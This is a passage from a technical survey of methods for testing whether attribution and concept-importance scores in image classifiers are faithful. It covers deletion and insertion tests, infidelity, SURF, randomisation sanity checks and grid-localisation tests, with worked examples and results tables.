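Questions about removal are much easier because there is only one value to try. One extra run of the upper network shows what happens without the wheel channel, and another shows what happens without both the wheel and hubcap channels. With ten concepts, one can run every mask and answer every such question without a linear approximation. I think this is the best reply to the impossibility results when the user knows what to ask. Scores are still useful for choosing which of 2,048 channels to ask about.

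### Models built to have exact scores

Another option is to change the network so that some of the conditions hold by design. Concept bottleneck models predict a set of concepts and then classify from those. When the classifier is a linear layer, as it often is, the concept scores are exact at that layer. But an ordinary network still predicts the concepts, and an output labelled "wheel" may respond to something other than wheels.

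*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) makes every logit an exact sum of contributions from the features below it by building the whole network from B-cos layers, which have no constants. Each unit multiplies an ordinary weighted sum by a factor that depends on how closely the input's direction matches the unit's weights. For a given input, these factors are fixed, so the layers above those features reduce to one matrix multiplication.

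FaCT also inserts a sparse autoencoder with no constant terms at a hidden layer and passes only its reconstruction to the layers above. The residual never reaches those layers, so the dictionary perfectly reconstructs the activation they use.

The matrix changes with the activation, though, so exact sums don't give exact removal effects. For example, a B-cos unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) and inputs (4, 3) has a weighted sum of 4.8, and the cosine between its weights and inputs is 0.96. With the usual setting, the unit multiplies the two and outputs 4.61.

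| | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contribution | 2.30 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Gradient times activation | 1.66 | 2.95 | 4.61 |
| Drop when removed alone | 2.69 | 3.17 | 5.86 |

Both sets of scores add up to the output, but they disagree with each other, and neither matches the removal effects. The B-cos contributions also don't show that removing the second input has the larger effect. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' claim that their scores reveal each concept's "exact impact" is therefore true only in the sense that the scores add up to the output.

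Even so, in deletion tests on 400 ImageNet photographs, removing concepts in order of contribution lowered the logit and the accuracy faster than removing them in order of plain gradient or Sobol index, especially at earlier layers. But both are weak baselines, since they can rank concepts wrongly even when the upper network is linear. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to Sobol indices, because the team had thousands of concepts to test and could use only an eighth of the sampling that CRAFT uses. Even that took over 32,000 runs per image.

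At the earlier layers, a few concepts were active on every image, and deleting them made accuracy collapse. The researchers suspect that these concepts represent the average activation, which an autoencoder without constants has to store in its concepts. Such a concept can have a large and correct contribution even though it carries no information about the particular photograph. When the researchers kept these concepts in place, the contribution scores still beat the other two scores.

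On ImageNet, adding the autoencoder reduced accuracy by less than 3 per cent compared with the same B-cos network, across the convolutional networks and vision transformers tested. On a dataset of bird species, the loss was below 1 per cent. These figures exclude any accuracy lost by replacing standard layers with B-cos layers. Processing 50,000 images took 108 to 112 seconds with the autoencoder, compared with 104 without it. Accuracy depended on how many concepts the network could use at once, and earlier layers needed more concepts to reach the same accuracy.

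## Testing scores by removing features or rebuilding the output

A layer with 2,048 channels has too many possible masks to run them all, so researchers testing its scores have to choose some. The standard removal tests differ mainly in which masks they use. In other tests, researchers try to rebuild the network's output on real inputs from the explanation alone, without removing any features.

### Deletion and insertion

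The deletion test removes features from the highest score to the lowest, and the insertion test restores them in the same order. A smaller area under the output curve is better for deletion, and a larger one for insertion. *Toward Faithfulness-guided Ensemble Interpretation of Neural Network* (Zhang and Mcmillan, 2025) describes the preservation test, which removes features from the lowest score to the highest. It uses the same masks as insertion, in reverse order, so the two tests are nearly the same.

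Both tests use only the order of the scores. In the three-feature network, g(a) = 2·a1 + 3·min(1, a2 + a3), the lists (2, 0, 0), (2, 1.5, 1.5) and (100, 1, 1) therefore get the same curves, although only the second correctly predicts the loss of 3 logits when the wheel and hubcap features are removed together.

Deletion and insertion can also disagree about which order is best:

| Order | Deletion curve | Insertion curve |
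|---|---|---|
| Road, wheel, hubcap | 5, 3, 3, 0 | 0, 2, 5, 5 |
| Wheel, road, hubcap | 5, 5, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 5, 5 |
| Wheel, hubcap, road | 5, 5, 2, 0 | 0, 3, 3, 5 |

The first order has the best deletion curve because road is the only feature whose loss the others can't make up for, while the second has the best insertion curve because wheel adds more than road when everything else is off. So no ranking of these three features is best on both tests. At the penultimate layer, by contrast, one ranking is always optimal for both.

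### Testing the size of the scores

μFidelity tests more than the order. It is the test from the previous section that removes random sets of features and correlates the drop in output with the sum of their scores.

Infidelity uses the same ingredients but measures the squared error instead:

infidelity = average over sets S of (Σ φi − [g(a) − g(a without S)])²,

where the sum runs over the features in S. Lower is better. A correlation stays the same if one multiplies every score by ten, but infidelity doesn't, so it tests whether a score of 1.5 really means 1.5 logits.

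The table applies both measures to the two lists for the three-feature network.

| Sets removed | Infidelity of (2, 0, 0) | Infidelity of (2, 1.5, 1.5) | Correlation for (2, 0, 0) | Correlation for (2, 1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairs | 3 | 1.5 | −1 | −1 |
| All eight masks | 2.25 | 1.13 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

Which list has the lower infidelity depends on how many features the test removes at a time. Removing wheel and hubcap lowers the logit by 3 and removing either of the other pairs lowers it by 2, but both lists give wheel and hubcap the lowest total. With only three pairs, this one mistake gives both lists a correlation of −1. The second list still has the lower infidelity for pairs, because it predicts the drop for wheel and hubcap exactly.

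Infidelity only makes sense for scores in units of the output, so it can't fairly test a Sobol index, which is a share of variance, or a TCAV score, which is a share of photographs. The name is also ambiguous, because *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a correlation over random removals, where higher values are better.

### Results for concepts and channels

Fel and colleagues applied the deletion, insertion and μFidelity tests to concepts by setting the coefficients of removed concepts to zero. (They write that insertion adds concepts in increasing order of importance, but this must be a mistake, because they count a higher curve as better.) Results on all three tests tended to be better in the later blocks of ResNet-50.

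This trend may mean that the scores are less accurate in early blocks, or it may mean that removing an early concept does less damage in any order because the many layers above can make up for the loss. Comparing each deletion or insertion curve with the curve for a random order at the same block would separate the two explanations. The tests also start from the rebuilt activation, so they can't detect a concept that is missing from the dictionary.

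*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) reports deletion and insertion tests on the channels of four larger networks. It calls the deletion test "concept flipping". For UNet and DeepLabV3+, which label every pixel of an image, the researchers measured the average logit over the predicted region. For YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, which draw boxes around objects, they measured the class logit of a predicted box. They tested various layers on 100 randomly chosen predictions per network and averaged the results over layers.

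The comparison covers the plain gradient, two scores based only on activation, and three variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP-ε stays closest to the basic rule, LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions, and LRP-z⁺ keeps only the positive ones. Each cell lists the flipping result, then the insertion result, and higher is better for both.

| Score | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
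|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-z⁺ | 4.57 / 4.96 | 2.52 / 2.62 | 1.85 / 2.46 | 1.20 / 1.65 |
| LRP-γ | 4.90 / 5.54 | 2.78 / 2.75 | 2.02 / 2.60 | 1.34 / 1.72 |
| LRP-ε | 4.32 / 5.18 | 3.24 / 3.27 | 2.39 / 2.78 | 1.45 / 1.37 |
| Gradient | 4.81 / 5.65 | 3.66 / 3.77 | 1.81 / 2.38 | 1.09 / 1.19 |
| Maximum activation | 3.03 / 3.72 | 2.10 / 2.36 | 1.46 / 2.15 | 0.83 / 1.15 |
| Mean activation | 2.91 / 3.63 | 2.11 / 2.36 | 1.43 / 2.09 | 1.00 / 1.35 |

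Activation alone did worst almost everywhere, which fits the earlier evidence that a strongly active channel may matter little to the output. The one clear exception is insertion on YOLOv6, where mean activation did better than the gradient. The other scores are much harder to choose among. On UNet, LRP-γ did best at flipping and the gradient did best at insertion. On YOLOv6, LRP-ε did best at flipping but came third at insertion.

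Dreyer and colleagues explain part of this pattern by how many channels the test sets to zero. The gradient and LRP-ε often produce the steepest change at first, because they capture the network's sensitivity to small changes. As the test sets more channels to zero, LRP-γ and LRP-z⁺ often do better. A single area combines the early and late parts of the curve, so looking at the curve itself is useful.

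They also used flipping to test whether dogs contributed to detections of frisbees, because some channels that responded to dogs had high scores for those detections. Switching these channels off lowered the frisbee logit by about 6 per cent when a dog was in the picture, but had no significant effect when there was no dog. In one photograph, painting the dog out made YOLOv6 miss the frisbee. This test is more convincing than an area under a curve because the prediction was specific and could easily have failed.

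### Off-distribution activations

Removal tests run the upper network on activations that the lower network may never produce. Kumar and Ahuja reject such tests altogether for this reason. They argue that a highly nonlinear model behaves unpredictably on inputs unlike real data, so the change in output may be poor evidence of how it treats real inputs. They cite earlier work in which researchers hid a model's reliance on an undesirable feature from explanation methods that use unrealistic inputs, by altering the model's behaviour only on those inputs.

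A small example shows how the problem arises at a hidden layer. Suppose that the wheel and hubcap detectors are either both 1 or both 0 on every real photograph. The two upper networks

3·min(1, a2 + a3) and 1.5·(a2 + a3)

then give the same output on every photograph. But removing wheel alone from a photograph that shows both costs nothing in the first network and 1.5 logits in the second. The training photographs give no reason to prefer one network to the other, so which removal effect the user sees is largely an accident of training.

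Both removal effects are real properties of their networks, so the objection is only about what one can conclude from the test. The effects matter to someone who plans to switch the wheel channel off, but less to someone who only wants to know how the network processes photographs.

Kumar and Ahuja also object that it is unclear how to delete a concept. Setting it to zero may leave traces behind or disturb other concepts. The published tests they survey differ widely in how they delete concepts. ACE paints the concept's pixels grey, MCD fills them in with generated background, and HU-MCD masks them throughout the network. CDISCO, which finds concepts by singular value decomposition, has one test that greys out pixels and another that zeroes the weights associated with a concept. Of the methods they list, only CRAFT removes the concept from the hidden layer's activation.

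Removing a concept from the photograph tests the lower network as well as the scores. Zhang and Mcmillan point out that masking pixels can accidentally activate hidden feature detectors unrelated to the image. For example, if the lower network responds to a black patch as it would to a tyre, masking the grass with that patch could raise the wheel detector's activation. A hidden-layer explanation might then fail the test even though its scores for the original activation were correct.

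The off-distribution objection is weak when one removes concepts directly at the last hidden layer. The logits are a linear function of that layer's activation, and a linear function behaves the same way on unfamiliar activations as on familiar ones. Kumar and Ahuja also study this layer, so their objection applies to the pixel-based tests in their survey but much less to CRAFT's tests.

### Retraining and better replacements

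One reply is to train the model on masked inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Zhang and Mcmillan summarise remove-and-retrain tests (ROAR) as removing features from the data, retraining the model on the result and measuring the change in accuracy. For a hidden layer, one could retrain only the layers above it on masked activations. If accuracy falls even after retraining, unfamiliar masks are unlikely to be the cause.

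However, the scores describe the original network, and the test now measures a different one. Suppose again that wheel and hubcap always appear together, and that the original upper network uses only wheel. A correct list gives wheel a high score and hubcap zero. Removing wheel from all the training activations lets the retrained network learn to use hubcap instead. If it does, accuracy doesn't fall, and the correct list looks wrong. Retraining therefore shows whether the removed features contained information unavailable elsewhere, but not whether the original network used them.

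Retraining also takes a lot of compute. Comparing five scoring methods at nine levels of removal requires 45 training runs, and more if one repeats them to average out the effect of the random seed.

A compromise that takes less compute is to fine-tune one copy of the network on randomly masked activations and use it to test every method. But this fine-tuning teaches the network to compensate for missing features, for example by using the hubcap feature when the wheel feature is absent, which the original network may not have done. Random masks also differ from the masks in a deletion test, which remove all the highest-scoring features together, so the deletion masks may still be out of distribution for the fine-tuned network.

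One can also leave the network unchanged and replace removed features with more realistic values. The average activation is easy to compute, but if a detector is always either 0 or 1, an average of 0.5 is no more realistic than zero. Copying the wheel detector's value from another photograph gives a value that does occur, but may combine an absent wheel with a visible hubcap. Avoiding such combinations requires drawing the wheel detector's value from those that are likely given the rest of the activation. Kumar and Ahuja accept that realistic replacements reduce the problem, but note that they require an accurate model of the data and averages over many dimensions, which take a lot of computation.

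Realistic replacements also change what the test measures. If the features wheel and hubcap always appear together, the only realistic value for wheel when hubcap is on is 1. Replacing wheel then has no effect, even in a network that uses wheel and ignores hubcap.

### Rebuilding the output from concepts

Rebuilding tests don't remove anything, so they don't require choosing a replacement. ICE's test rebuilds the activation from the concepts, runs the original upper network on it, and compares the output with the original output. Kumar and Ahuja describe the test's two measures. One is the error in the correct class's logit, divided by the size of that logit. The other is the share of images whose top class stays the same.

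ConceptSHAP looks for concepts that preserve the classifier's accuracy and scores them with Shapley values. To test the concepts, it trains a small network with a hidden layer of 500 units to turn their coefficients back into an activation. It then runs the upper network and reports

(accuracy from concepts − chance accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy).

If the classifier's accuracy is 90 per cent on the images, 70 per cent from the concepts alone, and 10 per cent by chance, the result is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

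Kumar and Ahuja point out that neither test uses the relevance scores. A method could assign random scores to its concepts and get the same result. The tests evaluate the dictionary and, for ConceptSHAP, also the small network, which may do some of what the explanation should do.

Their own test, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), includes the scores. For class i, its surrogate predicts the logit

ŷi = αi1·ui1 + αi2·ui2 + … + αiK·uiK,

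where uik is the coefficient of concept k for that class and αik is the concept's relevance score. The surrogate has no parameters to train. Kumar and Ahuja want it to be as simple as possible because it represents the mental arithmetic that a user has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction.

SURF then measures two errors. The logit error is the average absolute difference between the surrogate's logits and the network's, over all classes and images. The probability error, which ranges from 0 to 1, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities computed from those logits. If the network gives "car" a probability of 0.9 and "truck" 0.1, and the surrogate gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the probability error is 0.2.

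SURF measures error in both logits and probabilities because each measure can miss errors that the other catches. With 101 classes, a large error in the predicted class's logit barely changes the average logit error. A surrogate that gets the top class right can have a low probability error even if its other logits are wrong.

### A check with random explanations

To check the tests themselves, Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations of known quality for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes. The first, a perfect explanation, consists of the final layer's weights. Each class has one concept, which points in the direction of the class's weight vector, and the concept's score is the length of that vector. The second keeps these concepts but replaces their scores with random numbers between 0 and 1. The third uses random concepts as well as random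 scores. The table gives averages over ten random seeds.

| Test | Measure | Perfect | Random scores | Random scores and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | Probability error | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| SURF | Same top class | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| ICE | Probability error | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ICE | Same top class | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| ConceptSHAP | Probability error | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
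| ConceptSHAP | Same top class | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |

As expected, ICE's test doesn't detect random scores. ConceptSHAP's test does even worse, rating random concepts far above perfect ones. This looks like a training failure. The perfect coefficients determine every logit, and the small network could reproduce the logits by multiplying each coefficient by one suitable vector, but it evidently didn't learn to. A test that can fail this way is hard to trust, because a user can't tell whether a low score comes from bad concepts or bad training.

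SURF is the only test of the three to pass, but its design almost guarantees that. The perfect explanation is the set of numbers that makes SURF's formula equal the classifier, and random scores enter the formula directly. The check is therefore only weak evidence for SURF, though it is good evidence against using the other two tests to judge scores.

### The SURF benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods on the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) had one dictionary of 505 concepts for all classes and could use five concepts at a time.

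| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even for the SAE, the surrogate puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. The last four methods also have logit errors above 3.17, the error for random concepts with random scores in the previous experiment.

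The SAE's lead depends on the network. Its probability error was 0.226 on InceptionV3 but 0.567 on VGG11, where its surrogate agreed with the network's top class on only 62 per cent of images. On a vision transformer that estimates people's ages, its predictions differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average. Those of CDISCO, the only other method tested there, differed by 32.6 years.

Kumar and Ahuja partly blame class-specific dictionaries. A method that learns its "zebra" concepts only from zebra photographs still has to predict the zebra logit for a photograph of a piano, and its concepts may describe that activation very badly. SURF includes errors on all classes, so this affects most methods in the table, except the SAE and ConceptSHAP, which learn their concepts from all classes together.

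The low results for CRAFT and ICE may reflect mismatched units more than a lack of faithfulness. SURF multiplies each concept's coefficient by the method's score for that concept, which makes sense only if the score is a weight in logits per unit of coefficient. Kumar and Ahuja computed such weights for MCD and HU-MCD directly from the classifier, but kept CRAFT's Sobol indices and ICE's TCAV scores. Suppose a concept has a coefficient of 4 and a true weight of 2, so it contributes 8 logits. If its Sobol index is 0.3, SURF's surrogate adds only 4·0.3 = 1.2 logits.

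This would explain why CRAFT's surrogate picks the right top class on 90.6 per cent of images but has a probability error of 0.878. If all the logits are too small, the probabilities become nearly equal. A prediction that gives 101 classes equal probability has an error of 0.88 if the network gives its top class a probability of 0.89. Scores that are far too small would therefore be expected to produce an error about as large as CRAFT's, even if the concepts are good.

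Exact contributions would also fail under SURF. If a method correctly gave the concept in this example a score of 8, SURF would count the coefficient twice and predict 4·8 = 32 logits. In a deletion test at this layer, contributions get the best possible result and weights can get a worse one, while the reverse is true under SURF.

Kumar and Ahuja can reasonably argue that a relevance score should help the user arrive at the prediction, and that a Sobol index doesn't. But this benchmark doesn't show which method finds the best concepts. It would be fairer to compute the same kind of weight for every dictionary and report that result next to the original one.

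MCD and HU-MCD keep a leftover subspace that makes their scores add up to the logit. SURF's benchmark sets this subspace to zero because the user can't interpret it. This is stricter than MCD's design requires, but it seems right, because otherwise a method could get a perfect result by putting everything it failed to explain into the leftover subspace.

SURF only works at the final linear layer, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge. At an earlier layer, its surrogate would have some error even with the best possible scores, because no weighted sum can reproduce the nonlinear layers above it everywhere. One could subtract the error of the best linear fit to the same concepts and attribute the rest to the scores. At the final layer, computing the exact weights takes one multiplication per concept, so errors there are avoidable. But a method that does well there may still fail at layers where the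 exact answer is hard to compute.

A rebuilding test that uses only real inputs also can't show which of two features the network uses if they always have the same activation. For example, if wheel and hubcap always have equal activations, weights of (2, 3, 0), (2, 0, 3) and (2, 1.5, 1.5) all rebuild every real output equally well. Removing one of the two features would show which one the network uses, but that requires an off-distribution activation.

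### When the tests disagree

Different tests can rank the same methods differently. HU-MCD's developers reported that it was more faithful than MCD in a deletion test. Using SURF instead, Kumar and Ahuja found that HU-MCD was more faithful only for small numbers of concepts, and that MCD did better as the number grew.

*DeepFaith* covers such disagreements for LIME and Grad-CAM more broadly. Guo and colleagues evaluated many attribution methods with ten metrics on image, text and tabular classifiers. In their image tests, the methods score patches of the input, so the results bear only indirectly on hidden-layer scores. The table ranks LIME and Grad-CAM among 15 methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, using ranks worked out from the published values.

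| What the metrics do | LIME's ranks | Grad-CAM's ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the highest-scoring patches first (deletion and three variants) | 12, 12, 11, 12 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Keep the highest-scoring patches longest (insertion and one variant) | 2, 1 | 12, 10 |
| Correlate scores with changes in output (four metrics) | 14, 7, 12, 2 | 2, 8, 14, 10 |

LIME is second on insertion and twelfth on deletion, and Grad-CAM is exactly the reverse. The same conflict appears on three of the other four image tasks with usable results, where LIME beats Grad-CAM on insertion and loses on deletion. (The detailed table for a fifth, DeiT on ImageNet, repeats the numbers for another task.)

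Guo and colleagues summarise the ten metrics by averaging each method's ranks, which gives 7.0 for Grad-CAM and 8.5 for LIME. But four of the ten metrics are versions of deletion and only two are versions of insertion. If each of the three groups in the table counts equally, LIME averages 7.3 and Grad-CAM 7.7, so the order switches. The average rank therefore depends on how many versions of each test it includes.

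Guo and colleagues gave LIME only ten samples per explanation, whereas the original software uses 1,000 by default, so its ranks are weak evidence of how LIME performs in normal use. Such a rough estimate still came first and second on the insertion metrics, which raises doubts about those metrics.

On some metrics, every method did badly, which the ranks don't show. On the same task, the correlation between scores and the effects of random removals was at most 0.06 for every method, so even the best method's scores barely predicted the size of the drops.

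Guo and colleagues propose a way to resolve the disagreement. They prove that if one list of scores has the highest possible correlation with the output changes for every collection of removals, ranking features by those scores is also optimal for deletion, insertion and the other order-based metrics. They treat this list as a substitute for the missing ground truth.

But the list may not exist. In the three-feature network, removing road lowers the output more than removing hubcap, so road must have the higher score. But removing wheel and hubcap lowers it more than removing wheel and road, so hubcap must have the higher score, and no list can satisfy both. Whenever features can substitute for each other in this way, the theorem does not apply, and the user still has to decide which removals matter. Deletion is the natural test for finding features that the network can't do without, and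 insertion is the natural test for finding a small set that is enough for the prediction on its own. If a user will read the scores as amounts of logit, neither is enough, and infidelity on the removals that matter is a better test.

DeepFaith trains a network to produce scores. The network first learns to imitate explanations from existing methods, after those that do badly on the ten metrics are discarded, and then learns to maximise the correlation between its scores and the effects of removals. DeepFaith has the best average rank, or ties for it, on all 12 tasks. This shows that the training worked, but it can't show that DeepFaith is more faithful in ways the metrics don't measure, because DeepFaith used the same metrics to select its training data.

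Zhang and Mcmillan, who also optimise their explanations for a removal test, warn that the optimiser may find masks that keep the output high by activating irrelevant hidden features. The explanation then scores well without identifying what the network used. They try to prevent this by restricting how the mask can change the hidden activations. As evidence that the restriction preserves faithfulness inside the network, they say that the resulting pictures look better, but this supports plausibility rather than faithfulness.

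## Testing attribution methods where the right answer is known

Researchers can dispute almost any result from removal and rebuilding tests, because nobody knows how the network being tested works. In other tests, they know at least part of the right answer in advance because they scramble the network's weights, cut some of its connections, or train it on data with only one useful clue. They then check whether the attribution scores match what they did.

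### Scrambling the weights

Some published heatmaps look much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without using a neural network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test for such explanations, which replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and computes the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned.

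The main version of the test randomises the layers one after another, from the output down to the input, and compares the map with the original after each step. For Inception v3, this took 17 steps. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, so those methods passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, gave almost the same map for a completely random network as for the trained one. Guided Grad-CAM also failed, presumably because it multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map.

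Adebayo and colleagues don't say why Grad-CAM passed, but it may be because the channel weights in its formula are average gradients through the upper network. Randomising the upper network therefore changes the weights immediately. In the earlier example with a wheel channel (4, 0) and a road channel (0, 1), weights of 1 and 4 gave the map (4, 4). Random weights of 2 and −1 would give (8, −1), or (8, 0) after the ReLU. Once the randomisation reaches the lower network, the activations change as well.

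The change can be small, though. If every channel is most active on the object, any set of positive weights gives a map that is brightest there. This may explain why Grad-CAM passes or fails depending on how similarity is measured. By the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

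The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. The bird in one test photograph was still visible in their maps after several steps of randomization, and the rank correlation between absolute scores reflected this. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The same would happen at a hidden layer. Suppose four neurons have activations (8, 4, 2, 1) and the upper network adds them up, so gradient times activation also gives (8, 4, 2, 1). If random weights (−1.2, 0.9, −1.1, 0.8) replace the originals, the scores become (−9.6, 3.6, −2.2, 0.8). Their order by absolute value is unchanged, but the rank correlation between the signed scores is −0.4. The order persists because each score still includes the activation, which comes from the untouched lower network.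 A user who runs this test on hidden-layer scores should therefore keep the signs when comparing them.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly permuted labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. Such a network can't have learned any real relation between images and labels, so its explanations should differ from those of a normal network. Grad-CAM's maps did become more fragmented, but integrated gradients still showed the shape of the input clearly enough that an analyst might have mistaken the maps for legitimate ones.

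The original sanity checks did not include LIME. Its explanations should change with the weights, since it uses only the network's outputs. But because its patches follow the contours of the photograph, even an explanation of a random network would show recognisable outlines. A later rerun, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that all methods that leave the gradients unmodified, among which it counted DeepLIFT, are sensitive to randomisation.

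### Objections to the randomisation test

Pure noise does very well on this test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show why for SSIM, which contains the factor

(2·σAB + C) / (σA² + σB² + C),

where σA² and σB² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σAB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, identical patches give 1, while unrelated patches give 0.005. A method that ignored the network and drew random numbers each time would get one of the best possible results. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient may owe part of its success to being noisy.

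Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove this advantage by averaging each explanation over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing. The gradient-based methods then did worse, as expected, but the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. So noise seems to account for about a tenth of the gap, unless much of the noise remains after averaging.

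Their second repair drops the comparison of maps. It randomises the whole network at once and measures the relative increase in entropy,

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before,

where the entropy describes how evenly the scores spread over the bins of a histogram. A random network has no clear evidence for any class, so a faithful explanation should become less orderly. Noise no longer wins, because its entropy is the same before and after. However, a histogram ignores where the scores are. If randomising the network moved a heatmap's bright region from the dog to the sofa and changed nothing else, the measure would be zero.

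Randomising from the output down is also questionable, because it leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG16, randomised the rest and computed explanations with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The surface of a lake and a stretch of grass had little relevance both before and after randomisation. A faithful method must give this result, because if the lower layers don't respond to the lake, the upper layers can't either, whether they are trained or random. Likewise, a neuron with zero activation contributes nothing relative to a zero baseline, whatever the weights above it.

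Residual networks make this worse because their skip connections carry activations past each block unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, its logits were still clearly correlated with the original ones. An explanation should change little if the network still computes nearly the same thing. Hedström and colleagues recommend randomising layers from the input upwards, or comparing only the original and the fully random network.

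Binder and colleagues became suspicious of the randomisation test because its results conflict with those from occlusion. They covered parts of photographs with blurred patches and found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the effect much better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation does worse than all three in the randomisation test. The conflict doesn't show which test is wrong. Objects tend to have sharper edges than their backgrounds, so a method that merely finds edges might also do fairly well on occlusion.

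The result also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A random network may therefore respond to the digit, as a trained network should, so their maps can be similar even if the method is faithful.

To separate the two explanations, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to classify images as complete or incomplete. On this task, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, although it had not done so on ordinary digits. They conclude that the test may be too weak for choosing between methods. Their evidence is mainly example maps, which can easily mislead, but one clear example is enough to show that guided backpropagation sometimes responds to what a network has learned.

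Researchers still use the test in its original form. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises an image model from the output downwards and reports two measures of similarity, and the rank correlation falls more steeply than the ordinary correlation when only the final linear layer is random. The requirement behind the test is sound, and Binder and colleagues don't dispute it. An explanation that never changes with the weights can't be faithful. But passing shows only that the explanation changes, which random numbers also do. (SURF's check, which kept the network and randomised the explanation instead, tested the measure of faithfulness rather than the attribution method.)

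### Image grids with disconnected cells

Rao and colleagues test where the scores fall. They join four photographs into a 2 × 2 grid, choose the class of one of them and ask how much of the explanation lands in the correct cell. The localisation score is

L = positive scores inside the cell / positive scores in the whole grid.

A perfect map gets 1, and one that spreads its scores evenly gets 0.25. In the simplest version, called the grid pointing game, the four photographs show different classes and an otherwise ordinary network processes the whole grid. The network classifies each photograph with at least 99 per cent confidence when shown it alone.

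The right answer isn't really known in this version of the test. One grid, for example, contains two breeds of dog. The network can tell them apart in separate photographs, but fur in one cell still raises the logit for the breed in the other. The test therefore gives a lower score to a method that correctly highlights both dogs.

DiFull removes this ambiguity by changing the network. The convolutional layers process each photograph separately, and each cell's features go only to its own classifier. Pixels in the other three cells can't affect that classifier's output, so any score they receive is an error. DiPart is a milder version in which the convolutional layers process the whole grid as usual, but each classifier pools only the positions corresponding to its own cell. The receptive fields of those positions overlap the neighbouring cells, so pixels there can still have some influence.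 The two versions gave similar results.

In both, the top-left and bottom-right photographs belong to the same class, which tests whether a method marks everything that looks like the class or only what the classifier used.

Rao and colleagues ran all three versions on VGG19 and ResNet-152, with 2,000 attributions per method and version. They computed scores for the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer, and enlarged the hidden-layer maps to the size of the grid. The table summarises the results.

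| Method | Pointing game, input | Pointing game, last layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation, integrated gradients | poor | good | near-perfect at every layer |
| LRP, positive contributions only | good | good | near-perfect at every layer |
| Grad-CAM | poor | good | marks both photographs of the class |
| Occlusion | mixed | better | good, slightly worse at later layers |
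| RISE | poor | poor | poor |

Grad-CAM fails DiFull because it averages the gradient over positions. Suppose each of the four cells has one position, and a dog channel has an activation of 4 in the top-left and bottom-right cells and 0 elsewhere. The top-left classifier outputs the activation in its own cell, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 in the other cells. Grad-CAM weights the channel by the average, 0.25, which gives 1 to each dog and makes L 0.5. Multiplying the gradient by the activation at each position gives 4 to the top-left dog and 0 to the other. Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM also give each channel a single weight and have the same problem, but LayerCAM doesn't.

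RISE fails for a different reason. Rao and colleagues attribute the failure to its random masks, because an irrelevant pixel gets credit whenever it shares a mask with a relevant one. Part of the problem may be simpler, since RISE gives a pixel with no effect a score equal to the average output instead of zero. If the output is 1 when the correct cell is visible and 0 otherwise, and each cell is visible half the time, RISE gives the correct cell 1 and each of the others 0.5, so L is only 0.4. Subtracting the average of 0.5 from every score would raise L to 1, apart from sampling noise.

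LIME wasn't part of the comparison. Its regression already makes this correction, so the coefficients of disconnected patches should approach zero as the number of masks grows. With a realistic number of masks, they would still fluctuate, and the positive fluctuations would count as errors in L.

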